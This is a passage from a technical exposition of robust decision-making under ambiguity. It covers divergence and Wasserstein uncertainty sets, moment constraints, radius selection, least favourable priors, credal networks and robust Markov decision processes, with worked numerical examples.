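Inside the ball R(P‖Q) is at most r, and relative entropy is never negative, so E<sub>P</sub>[u] ≥ −λ log Z<sub>λ</sub> − λr. This bound holds for every λ. It is exact when P = P<sub>λ</sub> and R(P<sub>λ</sub>‖Q) = r, because then both inequalities become equalities. As λ falls from infinity towards zero, P<sub>λ</sub> moves continuously from Q to a distribution concentrated on the worst outcome that Q allows, so some λ meets the condition unless r is large enough for the ball to contain that extreme distribution. In that case the worst case is simply the lowest utility among the outcomes Q allows, and the bound approaches it as λ tends to zero. Hence

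$$\min_{R(P\|Q)\le r}\mathbb{E}_P[u]=\sup_{\lambda>0}\bigl\{-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_Q[e^{-u/\lambda}]-\lambda r\bigr\}.$$

The planner has to find only one number, λ, however many outcomes there are. The expression in braces is concave in λ, so a simple line search works, and each trial value takes one pass over the outcomes.

For action A, the worst-case prior lowers p from 0.95 until the radius runs out. The two actions tie at p = 101/110, so the choice flips at

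$$r=\tfrac{101}{110}\log\frac{101/110}{0.95}+\tfrac{9}{110}\log\frac{9/110}{0.05}\approx0.0090\text{ nats}.$$

The matching multiplier is λ ≈ 209, where the dual's two terms are 2.88 and −1.88, which sum to 1.00, the value of B. A ball and a penalty can produce the same tilted prior but different choices. With the penalty of λ = 200 in the previous section, p fell to about 0.916 and the planner kept A, because the formula added the penalty back to A's value. With a ball that reaches the same prior, A is worth only 0.8, so the planner picks B.

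The worst case has a closed form when utility is linear in a normally distributed quantity. If utility has mean μ and standard deviation σ under Q, the worst-case distribution for radius r is normal with mean μ − σ√(2r) and the same standard deviation. A radius of 0.009 nats lowers the mean by about 0.13 standard deviations.

### Other divergences

Relative entropy is a φ-divergence, meaning it has the form Σ<sub>s</sub> q<sub>s</sub> φ(p<sub>s</sub>/q<sub>s</sub>) for some convex function φ with φ(1) = 0. When q<sub>s</sub> is zero, the term is p<sub>s</sub> times the limiting slope of φ(t) as t grows. If this slope is infinite, every distribution in the ball gives zero probability to any outcome that has zero probability under Q.

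| Divergence of P from Q | φ(t) | Can add outcomes that Q rules out | Can remove outcomes that Q allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy | t log t − t + 1 | No | Yes |
| Likelihood, or R(Q‖P) | −log t + t − 1 | Yes | No |
| Total variation | half the absolute value of t − 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Pearson χ² | (t − 1)² | No | Yes |
| Neyman χ² | (t − 1)²/t | Yes | No |

The first two rows differ only in the order of P and Q, but this can reverse a decision. Suppose A had succeeded in all 20 trials. The nominal model then assigns failure zero probability, so a relative entropy ball of any radius contains only p = 1, and the planner chooses A. A likelihood ball of radius r contains every p from e<sup>−r</sup> to 1. At r = 0.096, which is roughly a 95 per cent confidence region for 20 trials, p can be as low as 0.908, and the planner chooses B.

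*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) lists among the shortcomings of divergence balls that they cannot reach unobserved outcomes. One remedy is to smooth the nominal model first. Bariletto and colleagues use a Dirichlet process, a standard Bayesian prior over distributions. After N observations, the centre of its posterior gives weight N/(α + N) to the observed frequencies and α/(α + N) to a prior guess, where α measures confidence in the guess. If α = 1, N = 20 and the guess gave an unobserved loss of 1,000 a probability of 0.1, the smoothed model gives that loss a probability of about 0.005. Distributions in a relative entropy ball around the smoothed model can then give the loss a higher probability.

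Every φ-divergence ball has a dual with two variables:

$$\max_{\eta,\;\lambda\ge0}\Bigl\{\eta-\lambda r-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_Q\Bigl[\phi^*\Bigl(\frac{\eta-u}{\lambda}\Bigr)\Bigr]\Bigr\},\qquad \phi^*(y)=\max_{t\ge0}\{yt-\phi(t)\}.$$

If φ has a finite slope k for large arguments and the ball may add new outcomes, the dual also requires η ≤ u<sub>min</sub> + λk. For relative entropy, solving for η gives the one-variable formula. For Pearson's χ², the worst-case value is at least E<sub>Q</sub>[u] − √(r·Var<sub>Q</sub>(u)), with equality when r is small, so the planner effectively penalises options whose utility varies a lot. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (2018) cites a 2013 result by Aharon Ben-Tal and colleagues that linear optimisation problems stay tractable under most choices of φ.

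### Wasserstein balls

Divergences compare probabilities outcome by outcome and ignore how far apart the outcomes are. If a shop has recorded daily demand of 100 and 102 units but never 101, a relative entropy ball around those records treats 101 as impossible. The Wasserstein distance instead measures the least work needed to turn Q into P, as if probability were sand. Let γ(ẑ, z) be the amount of probability moved from ẑ to z, and let d(ẑ, z) be the distance between them. Then

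$$W_1(P,Q)=\min_{\gamma}\sum_{\hat z,z}\gamma(\hat z,z)\,d(\hat z,z),$$

where γ must start from Q and end at P. A ball of radius r contains every distribution that Nature can reach with at most r units of work. It can include outcomes that no one has observed, and nearby ones cost less to reach. The dual has one multiplier, which acts as a price per unit of distance:

$$\min_{W_1(P,Q)\le r}\mathbb{E}_P[u]=\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Bigl\{\mathbb{E}_{\hat z\sim Q}\Bigl[\min_z\bigl(u(z)+\lambda d(\hat z,z)\bigr)\Bigr]-\lambda r\Bigr\}.$$

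For example, suppose action A can lead to success, a minor failure or a severe failure, with utilities of 10, −100 and −1,000. Their nominal probabilities are 0.95, 0.05 and 0, and neighbouring outcomes are one unit apart. Turning a minor failure into a severe one lowers utility by 900 per unit of distance. Turning a success into a severe failure lowers it by 1,010 over two units, or 505 per unit. The worst-case prior therefore shifts probability from minor failures first. At r = 0.01, a fifth of that probability moves to severe failure, and A's value falls from 4.5 to −4.5. The dual gives the same value at λ = 900.

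With n outcomes, testing each value of λ means comparing every pair of outcomes, which takes about n² steps. The inner problem can also be written as a linear programme with n² variables, one for the amount of probability moved between each pair. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) uses both forms state by state in robust planning.

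When outcomes fill a continuous space, the minimisation over z can be hard. The distance term is convex in z, so the problem is convex if utility is also convex in z, or equivalently if the loss is concave in z. If utility is the lowest of K convex functions, the planner can treat each function separately, which gives N × K convex problems for N data points. If utility is also concave in the decision, as it is in many piecewise linear problems, these problems and the choice of option can be combined into one convex programme. *Robust risk aggregation with neural networks* credits Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani and Daniel Kuhn with showing that, under mild assumptions, the robust problem around a discrete nominal model is in the same complexity class as the ordinary one.

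*Robust risk aggregation with neural networks* (2018) credits Georg Pflug and David Wozabal with the first study of such balls, in 2007. Pflug, Wozabal and Alois Pichler later applied them to investment and found that as the radius grows without limit, the best portfolio divides the money equally among all available assets.

If the utility is concave (the loss is convex) and outcomes can lie anywhere in the space, the worst-case value is E<sub>Q</sub>[u] − rL, where L is the steepest slope of the utility function. Usually no single prior attains this value, but priors that move a fraction ε of the probability over a distance r/ε approach it as ε shrinks to zero. If L is the same for every option, the Wasserstein ball has no effect on the decision. Suppose a planner must place a depot on a long road and loses one unit of utility for each kilometre between the depot and an uncertain delivery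 address. L is 1 wherever the depot stands, so every location loses the same r, and the robust choice is the nominal one at any radius.

The formula no longer applies if outcomes must stay within a bounded region. Finding the worst case then means minimising a concave function, which can have a separate local minimum at each corner of the region. Even without bounds, finding the steepest slope can be hard. Both difficulties can arise in two-stage problems, where the planner acts, sees the outcome and then takes the best corrective action. *Tractable Reformulations of Distributionally Robust Two-stage Stochastic Programs with ∞-Wasserstein Distance* (2019) cites a proof by Grani Hanasusanto and Kuhn that merely evaluating a first-stage decision under Wasserstein ambiguity is NP-hard in general.

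The ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius r limits the distance each piece of probability can move to r, rather than limiting the average distance. The worst-case expected utility is the average, under the nominal distribution, of the lowest utility within r of each outcome. Engineers who train neural networks on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors, minimise the corresponding worst-case average loss.

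### Sets defined by moments

A moment set contains every distribution with given averages, such as a known mean and variance, and requires no nominal model. The dual problem is to maximize the expectation of a simple function that never exceeds the utility. If the mean and variance are known, this function is a quadratic, and its expectation is the same for every prior in the set.

Suppose Z has mean 0 and variance 1, and the planner's utility is −1 if Z is at least 3 and 0 otherwise. The quadratic −(3z + 1)²/100 never exceeds this utility, and its expectation is −(9 + 1)/100 = −0.1, so the chance of a loss is at most 10 per cent. A prior that puts probability 0.1 on 3 and 0.9 on −1/3 has the right mean and variance and reaches this bound. Under a normal distribution, the chance would be about 0.13 per cent. Very different distributions can share the same mean and variance, so they stay in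 the set even if more data determines both exactly.

For a vector of d uncertain quantities with known means and covariances, the number of dual variables grows with d², and each possible value of the vector adds a constraint. If utility is the minimum of finitely many quadratics and the vector can take any value, these constraints reduce to requiring that a few matrices have no negative eigenvalues. The problem is then a semidefinite programme, which standard methods solve efficiently to any reasonable accuracy. Conditions on third and higher moments generally make the problem NP-hard, although increasingly large semidefinite programmes can approximate it.

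A planner may also have several sources of data, each suited to a different kind of set. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) develops tractable approximations for problems that combine Wasserstein, φ-divergence and moment sets.

### Choosing the radius

A concentration bound limits the chance that a sample of size N is far from the true distribution. If the set contains the true distribution with probability 95 per cent, then with at least that probability every option's true value is at least its worst-case value. The guarantee covers all options at once, so it still holds after the planner has used the data to choose one.

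With two outcomes, the chance that R(Q‖P) exceeds r, where Q is the observed frequency and P the truth, is at most 2e<sup>−Nr</sup>. For 20 trials and 95 per cent confidence, this gives r = 0.184. A large-sample approximation gives a smaller radius, 3.84/(2N) = 0.096, but its 95 per cent is only approximate in a sample of 20. A Bayesian can instead start with a prior over p, update it on the trials and keep the central 95 per cent of the posterior. Such a credible set contains the true p with 95 per cent probability given the data, provided that the planner accepts the initial prior. For 19 successes in 20 trials, the methods give these results:

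| Source of the 95 per cent set | Lowest p | Worst-case value of A |
|---|---|---|
| L1 concentration bound | 0.646 | −28.9 |
| Relative entropy concentration bound | 0.714 | −21.5 |
| Credible set from a uniform prior | 0.762 | −16.2 |
| Large-sample likelihood region | 0.798 | −12.2 |

All four lead the planner to choose B. If A kept succeeding 95 per cent of the time, the planner would switch to A after about 250 trials with the likelihood region, 480 with the relative entropy bound and 1,820 with the L1 bound. With d uncertain quantities, where d is above 2, the radius of a Wasserstein ball shrinks in general like N<sup>−1/d</sup>, so halving it in ten dimensions takes about a thousand times as much data.

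A confidence region for the whole distribution is often larger than the planner needs because it protects against errors in every direction, including many that barely affect the option under study. With 100 possible outcomes, a large-sample likelihood region has a radius of about 123/(2N). A radius of 3.84/(2N), the same as with two outcomes, is enough for a valid lower bound on the expected utility of one option fixed in advance. The larger radius is 32 times the smaller, and since the worst-case loss grows roughly with the square root of a small radius, it makes the planner's safety margin almost six times as wide. Kuhn and colleagues report a 2019 result by Henry Lam that likelihood sets whose radius shrinks like 1/N give the least conservative bound of this kind in large samples. A set this small will usually not contain the true distribution. Its guarantee also weakens if the planner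 uses the same data to pick the best of many options, because the chosen option may look best only by chance.

To choose the radius by cross-validation, the planner holds back part of the data, makes the robust choice from the rest at several radii, and keeps the radius that does best on the held-back part. This often avoids excess caution, but it doesn't guarantee that the set contains the truth or that the worst-case value is a lower bound. It can also fail when large losses are rare. Suppose the planner holds back each of the 20 trials in turn and uses relative entropy balls. With a radius near zero, the planner always chooses A and averages 4.5. With a radius above about 0.0074, the planner chooses B whenever the remaining data include the failure. When the failure is held back, the other 19 trials are all successes, so the ball contains only p = 1, and the planner chooses A and loses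 100. The average is then −4.05, so cross-validation selects a radius near zero because of a single failure.

These methods all assume that future outcomes come from the same process as the data. If the process may have changed, the planner has to enlarge the set by an amount that cannot be estimated from the sample. This is simple with total variation and Wasserstein distances because they obey the triangle inequality. If the sample may be off by up to 0.03 and the process may since have moved by up to 0.05, a radius of 0.08 covers both. Relative entropy does not obey the inequality, so adding the two radii may leave the true distribution outside the ball.

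## Single decisions with large or unstructured sets

Probability intervals, divergence balls and many Wasserstein balls are regular enough that the inner problem reduces to a sort or a search over one or two multipliers. A planner's knowledge often doesn't define such a regular set. For example, a planner may have a few averages, some assumptions about which events are independent, and rough limits on a dozen conditional probabilities. Finding the worst case over the resulting set can take impractically long, even for a single decision.

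### Extreme points

An option's expected utility is linear in the prior, so mixing priors cannot give a lower expected utility than the worst prior in the mixture. When there are finitely many outcomes, some extreme point of a closed convex set of priors, meaning a member that is not a mixture of other members, therefore attains the minimum. If five experts each supply a prior, the planner can find an option's worst case over the infinitely many mixtures by evaluating the option once under each expert's prior.

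Limits on probabilities can produce far more extreme points. If there are 100 outcomes and none can have a probability above 0.02, each extreme point gives 0.02 to each of 50 outcomes and nothing to the rest, so there are about 10<sup>29</sup> extreme points. The planner does not need to list them, because the greedy method for probability intervals finds the worst case directly by giving 0.02 to each of the 50 outcomes with the lowest utilities. More generally, if a manageable number of linear inequalities describes the set, linear programming finds the worst case in polynomial time, however many extreme points there are.

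Linear programming doesn't help when there are too many outcomes. A machine with 50 parts, each working or broken, has about 10<sup>15</sup> possible states. Suppose the loss is 1 if the parts meet every condition on a list, with conditions such as "part 3 is broken or part 8 works", and 0 otherwise. If the set contains every prior, the worst-case expected loss is 1 when some state of the machine meets all the conditions, and 0 when none does. Determining whether such a state exists is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-hard problem.

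### Moment constraints

When outcomes fill a continuous range, a prior has infinitely many degrees of freedom, but a planner who knows only a few averages can still search over a finite number of parameters. Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues (2010) illustrate this with a seesaw in *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification*. Suppose a quantity Y lies between 0 and 1 with mean m, and the planner wants the highest possible probability that Y is at least a, where a is greater than m. The probability acts like weight on a plank that must balance at m. The most weight can sit at or beyond a when it is all exactly at a, where it has the least leverage, and the rest is at 0. The highest probability is therefore m/a, so if the mean is 0.2, Y reaches 0.8 with probability at most 0.25.

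The same idea works for any k averages. If a prior's finitely many points are fixed and only their probabilities vary, the probabilities must satisfy k + 1 linear equations, one for each average and one that makes them sum to 1. A linear programme with k + 1 equations has an optimal solution with at most k + 1 non-zero variables, so Nature can do at least as well using at most k + 1 of the points. *Convex Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (2013) credits the general reduction to Rogosinski. Owhadi and his co-authors build on later work by Winkler, who described the extreme points of sets defined by moments.

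The main test case is a steel ball, 1.778 mm across, fired at a steel plate. The plate's thickness, the angle and the speed vary independently within known ranges, but their distributions are unknown. The average area of the hole is known to lie between 5.5 and 7.5 mm². The task is to find the highest probability, consistent with these facts, that the ball fails to pierce the plate. With two of the three distributions fixed, the third has to satisfy a constraint on only one average, so it needs at most two points. The search therefore involves nine numbers: two positions and one probability for each input. A standard inequality that uses only the lowest allowed average area and the largest effect of each input gives a bound of 66.4 per cent, which is valid but not the tightest possible.

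A finite search can still be hard. The positions of the points usually enter the problem non-linearly, so a search can stop at a local optimum. The number of variables can also grow exponentially if the planner is unsure how the inputs determine the result. For a problem of this kind with K inputs, *Optimal uncertainty quantification for legacy data observations of Lipschitz functions* (2012) reduces the search to a finite one whose dimension includes a 2<sup>K</sup> term. With one-dimensional inputs, the search has 1,054 variables when K is 10 and more than a billion when K is 30.

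### Estimating a bounded mean

The inner problem, in which the option is fixed, has a solution at an extreme point of the set. The least favourable prior need not be an extreme point, because the planner's best response changes with the prior. The best achievable expected loss is a minimum of linear functions of the prior, so it is concave and can have its maximum anywhere in the set.

Statisticians have studied this most closely in the bounded normal mean problem. An unknown number θ lies between −m and m, and the planner estimates it from one observation Y, equal to θ plus standard normal noise. The loss is the squared error, and the set contains every prior on the interval. Each extreme point of the set puts all the probability on one value of θ. Choosing such a prior would be useless to Nature, because the planner would name that value and make no error.

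Nature might instead put half the probability on each endpoint. By Bayes' rule, the planner's best estimate after seeing y is then m·tanh(my). This prior is least favourable if the estimator's expected squared error is at least as large at the endpoints as anywhere between them. In that case no other prior can increase the error, and the estimator and prior form a saddle point. George Casella and William Strawderman showed in 1981 that the condition holds for m up to about 1.057. Numerical integration shows what happens on either side of the threshold:

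| m | Prior | Expected squared error at θ = 0 | At θ = ±m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half on each endpoint | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| 1.5 | Half on each endpoint | 1.22 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 | 0.31 on zero, the rest split between the endpoints | 0.56 | 0.56 |

At m = 1.5, the estimator for the two-point prior leans so strongly towards the endpoints that its error is large when θ is near zero. Moving some of the prior's probability to θ = 0 therefore makes it less favourable. When that probability is 0.31, the corresponding estimator has equal errors at the three points and smaller errors between them, so this prior is least favourable. The best linear estimator multiplies y by m²/(1 + m²) and has a worst-case error of 0.69, almost a quarter more than the minimax error of 0.56.

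The least favourable prior needs more points as the interval [−m, m] grows. The error of a Bayes estimator is an analytic function of θ, and a non-constant analytic function reaches its maximum at only finitely many places in a bounded interval. The least favourable prior therefore has finitely many points. *A Dimensionality Reduction Method for Finding Least Favorable Priors* (2022) credits Ghosh with proving this in 1964. *Fisher Information and Support Complexity of Gaussian Mixtures* (Barletta and Dytso, 2026) proves that the number of points grows at least as fast as m√(log m). Its bounds require at least 32 points at m = 100, each with a probability of at most 4 per cent. For large m, the distribution of the points approaches the density cos²(πθ/2m)/m, which peaks at zero and vanishes at the endpoints.

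### Algorithms for least favourable priors

Peter Kempthorne's 1987 algorithm makes the same kind of correction as the step from two points to three. It starts with a prior on a few points, computes the best estimator for it, and finds the value of θ at which that estimator does worst. It adds this value to the prior, rechooses the points and probabilities to maximize the planner's best expected loss, and repeats. Points that lose all their probability drop out. *Learning to learn from data* (Luedtke, Carone and colleagues, 2020) points out that this method and an earlier one by Nelson converge to the minimax procedure, but that nobody has established how fast. Both methods need a new Bayes estimator at every step, which takes a lot of computation when the prior has many points. The paper also shows, in a simple example, that the number of points grows exponentially with the number of unknown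 parameters.

An alternative is to fix a grid of values in advance and adjust only their probabilities. Montiel Olea and Zubova (2026), in *Approximate Minimax Estimation of a Bounded Normal Mean via Stochastic Mirror Ascent*, simulate data at every grid point, measure the current estimator's error there, and shift probability towards the points with large errors. They prove how many grid points and iterations are enough for a given accuracy. For m between 1 and 4, their estimators had worst-case errors 6 to 18 per cent below that of the best linear estimator. The largest possible improvement for any m is 20 per cent. On a personal computer, the run took about 45 seconds at m = 1.6 and about two hours at m = 3. Stopping the m = 3 run after 15 minutes reduced the improvement from about 14 per cent to almost 6 per cent.

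Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues (2025) note in *Epsilon-Minimax and Epsilon-Maximin Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* that finding an exact minimax solution is NP-hard in general. They instead let the planner randomise over a menu of I decision rules whose expected losses lie between 0 and M. Their algorithm, Hedge, repeatedly finds the worst parameter for the current mixture and lowers the probability of rules that do badly under that parameter. After 2M² ln(I)/ε² rounds, the mixture's worst-case loss is within ε of the best possible for the menu. With 1,000 rules, losses between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, that is about 138,000 rounds. The bound doesn't include the work of finding the worst parameter in each round, which may itself be hard.

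Aradillas Fernández and colleagues also warn against the common shortcut of computing a nearly least favourable prior and using the best response to it. In one of their examples, that response is not close to minimax. Even when the prior is exactly least favourable, a best response to it may not be minimax if several tie, as in Ellsberg's urn. The shortcut is safe for the bounded normal mean, where squared error makes the best response unique and Montiel Olea and Zubova prove that their estimator converges to the minimax one.

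Luedtke and colleagues train two neural networks against each other, which avoids computing Bayes estimators. The first network represents a prior by turning random noise into parameter values. The second takes a simulated data set and returns an estimate. Training alternates between updating the first network to increase the expected loss and updating the second to reduce it. For a bounded normal mean, the trained estimator's worst-case error was within 5 per cent of the minimum on various intervals. With 50 observations and both the mean and standard deviation unknown, its worst-case error was lower than that of maximum likelihood by 2.1 per cent for the mean and 23.5 per cent for the standard deviation.

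In one regression problem, however, the trained estimator's worst-case error was 8 per cent above that of ordinary least squares. Alternating training also failed to produce a useful procedure for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, so Luedtke and colleagues switched to a slower method that searches for a bad distribution before each update. The result is hard to check, because finding the distribution on which a procedure does worst is generally NP-hard too. A search that misses this distribution underestimates the procedure's worst-case error.

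Qiu and Luedtke (2020), in *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge*, extend the approach to sets of priors with moment constraints. They put a grid over the possible data-generating distributions, find the worst prior on the grid by linear programming, and train a neural network against it. They then add distributions that fit the prior information and on which the network does badly. In one test, the estimator used 100 observations sorted into categories to predict how many new categories another 200 would reveal. The expected number was 48. One set of priors required a mean between 45 and 50 and at least a 95 per cent chance of a value between 40 and 55. With that set, the mean squared error was 22, compared with 146 and 265 for two existing estimators that had no such information. The ranges closely surrounded the true value, and with much wider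 ranges the error was 76.

The gain was smaller for estimating entropy, a measure of diversity, which statisticians already do well. Strong prior information lowered the error from 0.041 to 0.033, but with almost no prior information the new estimator was slightly worse, at 0.046. In a simpler problem with a known solution, the algorithm came very close to that solution. Harder problems have no known solution to check against, and Qiu and Luedtke acknowledge that their stopping rule can end the search too early if the newest grid points are uninformative.

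### Credal networks

A Bayesian network stores a joint distribution as a graph. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given its parents, the variables with arrows pointing to it, and the probability of any complete outcome is a product of table entries. A credal network replaces each distribution in these tables with a set of distributions. This is a natural way to record partial knowledge, but multiplying uncertain probabilities makes the worst case hard to find, as it does in some robust MDPs.

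Suppose one machine is running with a probability p between 0.4 and 0.6, another is running with a probability q between 0.3 and 0.6, and the planner wins 1 if both are in the same state. If the machines are independent, the chance of winning is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). This is linear in each probability separately, so the worst case is at one of four corners:

| | q = 0.3 | q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
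| p = 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The lowest value is 0.46. A search that starts at p = 0.4 and q = 0.6, where the value is 0.48, and changes one probability at a time stops immediately, because either change raises the value. With 50 intervals instead of two, there are about 10<sup>15</sup> corners.

This calculation assumes strong independence, which means that every extreme point of the joint set factorises along the graph. Epistemic irrelevance is weaker and requires only that learning the first machine's state leaves the planner's interval for q unchanged. Nature may then set q to 0.3 when the first machine is running and to 0.6 when it is not. With p = 0.6, the chance of winning falls to 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.34. This bound is more cautious, but Nature's choices can be easier to compute because q no longer has to be the same in both states of the first machine.

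Cassio de Campos and Fabio Cozman studied how hard the problem is under strong independence. *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assesments* (2012) shows that it is NP<sup>PP</sup>-complete for general graphs. PP contains questions about whether most of a vast number of cases pass a test, and exact inference in an ordinary Bayesian network is about this hard. NP<sup>PP</sup> contains questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer could check if it could answer PP questions instantly. Here the proof is a choice of corner for every table, and checking it means solving an ordinary Bayesian network.

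The hardness proof starts from a problem called E-MAJSAT. The input is a logical formula with two groups of variables, and the problem is to decide whether some setting of the first group makes the formula true for most settings of the second. In the corresponding credal network, each variable in the first group can have any probability from 0 to 1, each variable in the second group has probability 1/2, and additional nodes evaluate the formula. The highest probability that the formula is true exceeds 1/2 exactly when the answer to the E-MAJSAT problem is yes.

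Simpler graphs make inference easier, but only with further restrictions. A polytree has at most one path between any two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Inference in polytrees is still NP-complete in general, but takes polynomial time if every variable has only two values. *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2013) proves that under strong independence, inference is NP-hard even in trees whose variables have three values. Under epistemic irrelevance, inference in trees takes polynomial time, but the paper shows that this is unlikely to extend to polytrees. *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017) presents this weaker assumption as a practical alternative for several kinds of inference, but says its bounds may be too cautious to be useful.

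For other networks, planners use approximations. Alessandro Antonucci, de Campos and colleagues proposed in 2015 to fix all the tables but one, solve a linear programme for the remaining table, and move on to the next. Another method, loopy 2U, applies the exact algorithm for two-valued polytrees to graphs with loops and repeats it until the answers stop changing, but it has no general guarantee of accuracy. A search over corners can stop at 0.48 when the true minimum is 0.46, which makes an option look better than it is. A method that enlarges the set can make an option look worse than it is, which is the safer error for a worst-case planner.

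### Brittle conclusions from data

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, prove that data can make the range of conclusions almost as wide as possible instead of narrowing it. Suppose a planner wants the mean of an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 and sees n independent observations, each to within a precision δ. A prior here is a distribution over possible distributions. The planner specifies a probability density over the possible values of the first k moments and admits every prior consistent with it. As δ shrinks to zero, the lowest posterior estimate of the mean over this set tends to 0 and the highest tends to 1. This holds for every k and n, so specifying more moments or collecting more observations does not prevent it.

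A small change to a model can greatly change its posterior estimate. Suppose a family of distributions has a parameter θ with a uniform prior, and the mean rises from near 0 to near 1 as θ does. If the single observation is 0.5, the posterior estimate of the mean is 1/2. Now suppose that, for every θ below 0.999, the density is cut to a billionth of its value in a very narrow interval around 0.5. The distributions hardly change, but the observation is now overwhelming evidence against every θ below 0.999, and the estimate jumps to nearly 1.

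The theorem depends on a set of priors with infinitely many unspecified features and on sufficiently precise observations. Bayesian conclusions remain robust if there are finitely many possible outcomes, or if finitely many parameters capture everything the planner is unsure about. Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson proposed relaxing the precision condition by updating on the event that the model produces data close to those observed, rather than exactly those data. This gives a narrow gap much less influence.

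One objection is that the worst priors are tailored to the data. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan reply that any search for the worst posterior conclusion tailors them this way. To address a second objection, that such priors make the observed data absurdly improbable, they require every candidate distribution to give the data a probability within a factor α of a reference value. In another example, the planner wants the probability that an outcome is at least 3/4, which the prior information limits to at most 1/2 before any data arrive. When α is 1, the planner learns nothing from the data and the upper limit stays at 1/2. It rises to 0.8 when α is 2 and to 0.99 when α is 10. If the factor applies to each observation separately, even a factor of 1.1 raises the limit to about 0.98 after 20 observations. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan conclude that learning and robustness conflict.

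Restricting the set to models within a small relative entropy of a nominal model would exclude some of these priors. Owhadi and his co-authors object that nobody can verify such closeness from discrete data, and that in some applications the relative entropy between most pairs of models is infinite. This objection is strongest when the planner needs to certify that a system is safe, and weaker when the planner has good reason to trust a smooth parametric model.

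The result also depends on when Nature chooses the prior. Owhadi and his co-authors let the worst prior change with the data, and describe the result as an extreme case of dilation, in which new information widens a range of probabilities. A planner who commits to an estimator before seeing the data faces a much milder problem. For any distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, the average of n independent observations estimates the mean with an expected squared error of at most 1/(4n), so the same limit holds under every prior. With 100 observations the limit is 0.0025, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.05, even though the posterior estimates across the set may range from almost 0 to almost 1.

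## Planning when the worst case can be chosen state by state

Credal networks are hard to evaluate because their uncertain probabilities multiply, and the same thing happens when a planner acts repeatedly. The chance of a history is a product of transition probabilities, so a change in one of them alters the effect of the others. In a robust MDP with uncertainty set U, the planner wants the policy π that achieves

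$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in U}\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Bigr].$$

For an arbitrary U, finding the minimum can be NP-hard even for one policy. The problem becomes much easier when Nature can choose the transition probabilities independently for each state.

### Rectangular sets

An uncertainty set U is sa-rectangular if Nature can freely combine choices from a separate set U<sub>s,a</sub> of next-state distributions for each state s and action a. It is s-rectangular if Nature can freely combine choices from a separate set U<sub>s</sub> for each state s, where each member of U<sub>s</sub> specifies the next-state distributions for all the actions in that state. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular. Grand-Clément gives a test for s-rectangularity. U is s-rectangular if and only if, for any two of its members, every combination that copies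 each state's transition probabilities from one or the other also belongs to U.

An sa-rectangular set is natural when the planner has separate data for each state and action, such as counts of observed outcomes. An s-rectangular set suits an unknown that affects several actions at once. For example, a shop owner may have three models of demand, for low, normal and peak seasons, and consider any mixture of them possible. The set is s-rectangular if the weights on the three models can differ between states but not between actions, and sa-rectangular if they can also differ between actions. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) study sets of mixtures like these in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*.

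Jay Satia and Roy Lave used sa-rectangular sets in the first paper on robust MDPs, in 1973. Robert Givan, Sonia Leach and Thomas Dean later studied interval MDPs, in which each transition probability has a lower and upper limit. The modern sa-rectangular theory comes from the 2005 papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui. Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem developed and named the s-rectangular theory in 2013.

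To make U contain the true transition probabilities with 95 per cent probability, a planner with 100 state-action pairs may have to build each U<sub>s,a</sub> at 99.95 per cent confidence, so that the chances of error add up to no more than 5 per cent. The worst case can then combine the worst distribution from each of the 100 sets, even if the data make that combination very unlikely.

### The robust Bellman equation

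Consider a fixed stationary policy π, and let π(a | s) be the probability that it takes action a in state s. If the transition probabilities are P and the next state s′ has value v(s′), the one-step value of s is

$$(T_{\pi,P}\,v)(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\bigr].$$

The worst-case version takes the minimum in each state:

$$v(s)=\min_{P\in U}\,(T_{\pi,P}\,v)(s)\quad\text{for every } s.$$

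This equation always has exactly one solution v, which is a lower bound on the policy's value under every P in U, whether or not U is rectangular. For any such P, the minimum is no larger than the one-step value under P, so v ≤ T<sub>π,P</sub>v in every state. Raising the values of the next states cannot lower a one-step value, so applying T<sub>π,P</sub> repeatedly to v gives values that never decrease and that converge to the policy's value under P.

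The remaining step is to show that some member of U attains this bound. The minimum in state s involves only the transition probabilities out of s, so each state's minimum can be found separately. If U is rectangular, the minimizing probabilities for all the states together form one P\* that belongs to U. Then v = T<sub>π,P\*</sub>v, so v is the policy's value under P\*.

Only this last step needs rectangularity. Suppose one unknown probability p governs the transitions out of two states, and the planner is hurt by a high p in one state and a low p in the other. The recursion uses the high value in the first state and the low value in the second, although no member of U contains both values. Li and colleagues point out that the recursion's solution may then differ from the true worst-case value.

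To find the best policy, the planner chooses the action probabilities π<sub>s</sub> separately in each state. The robust Bellman equation for an s-rectangular set is

$$V(s)=\max_{\pi_s}\;\min_{P_s\in U_s}\;\sum_a\pi_s(a)\sum_{s'}P_s(s'\mid a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\bigr].$$

If U is sa-rectangular, Nature can minimise separately for each action, so the planner only has to compare one number per action:

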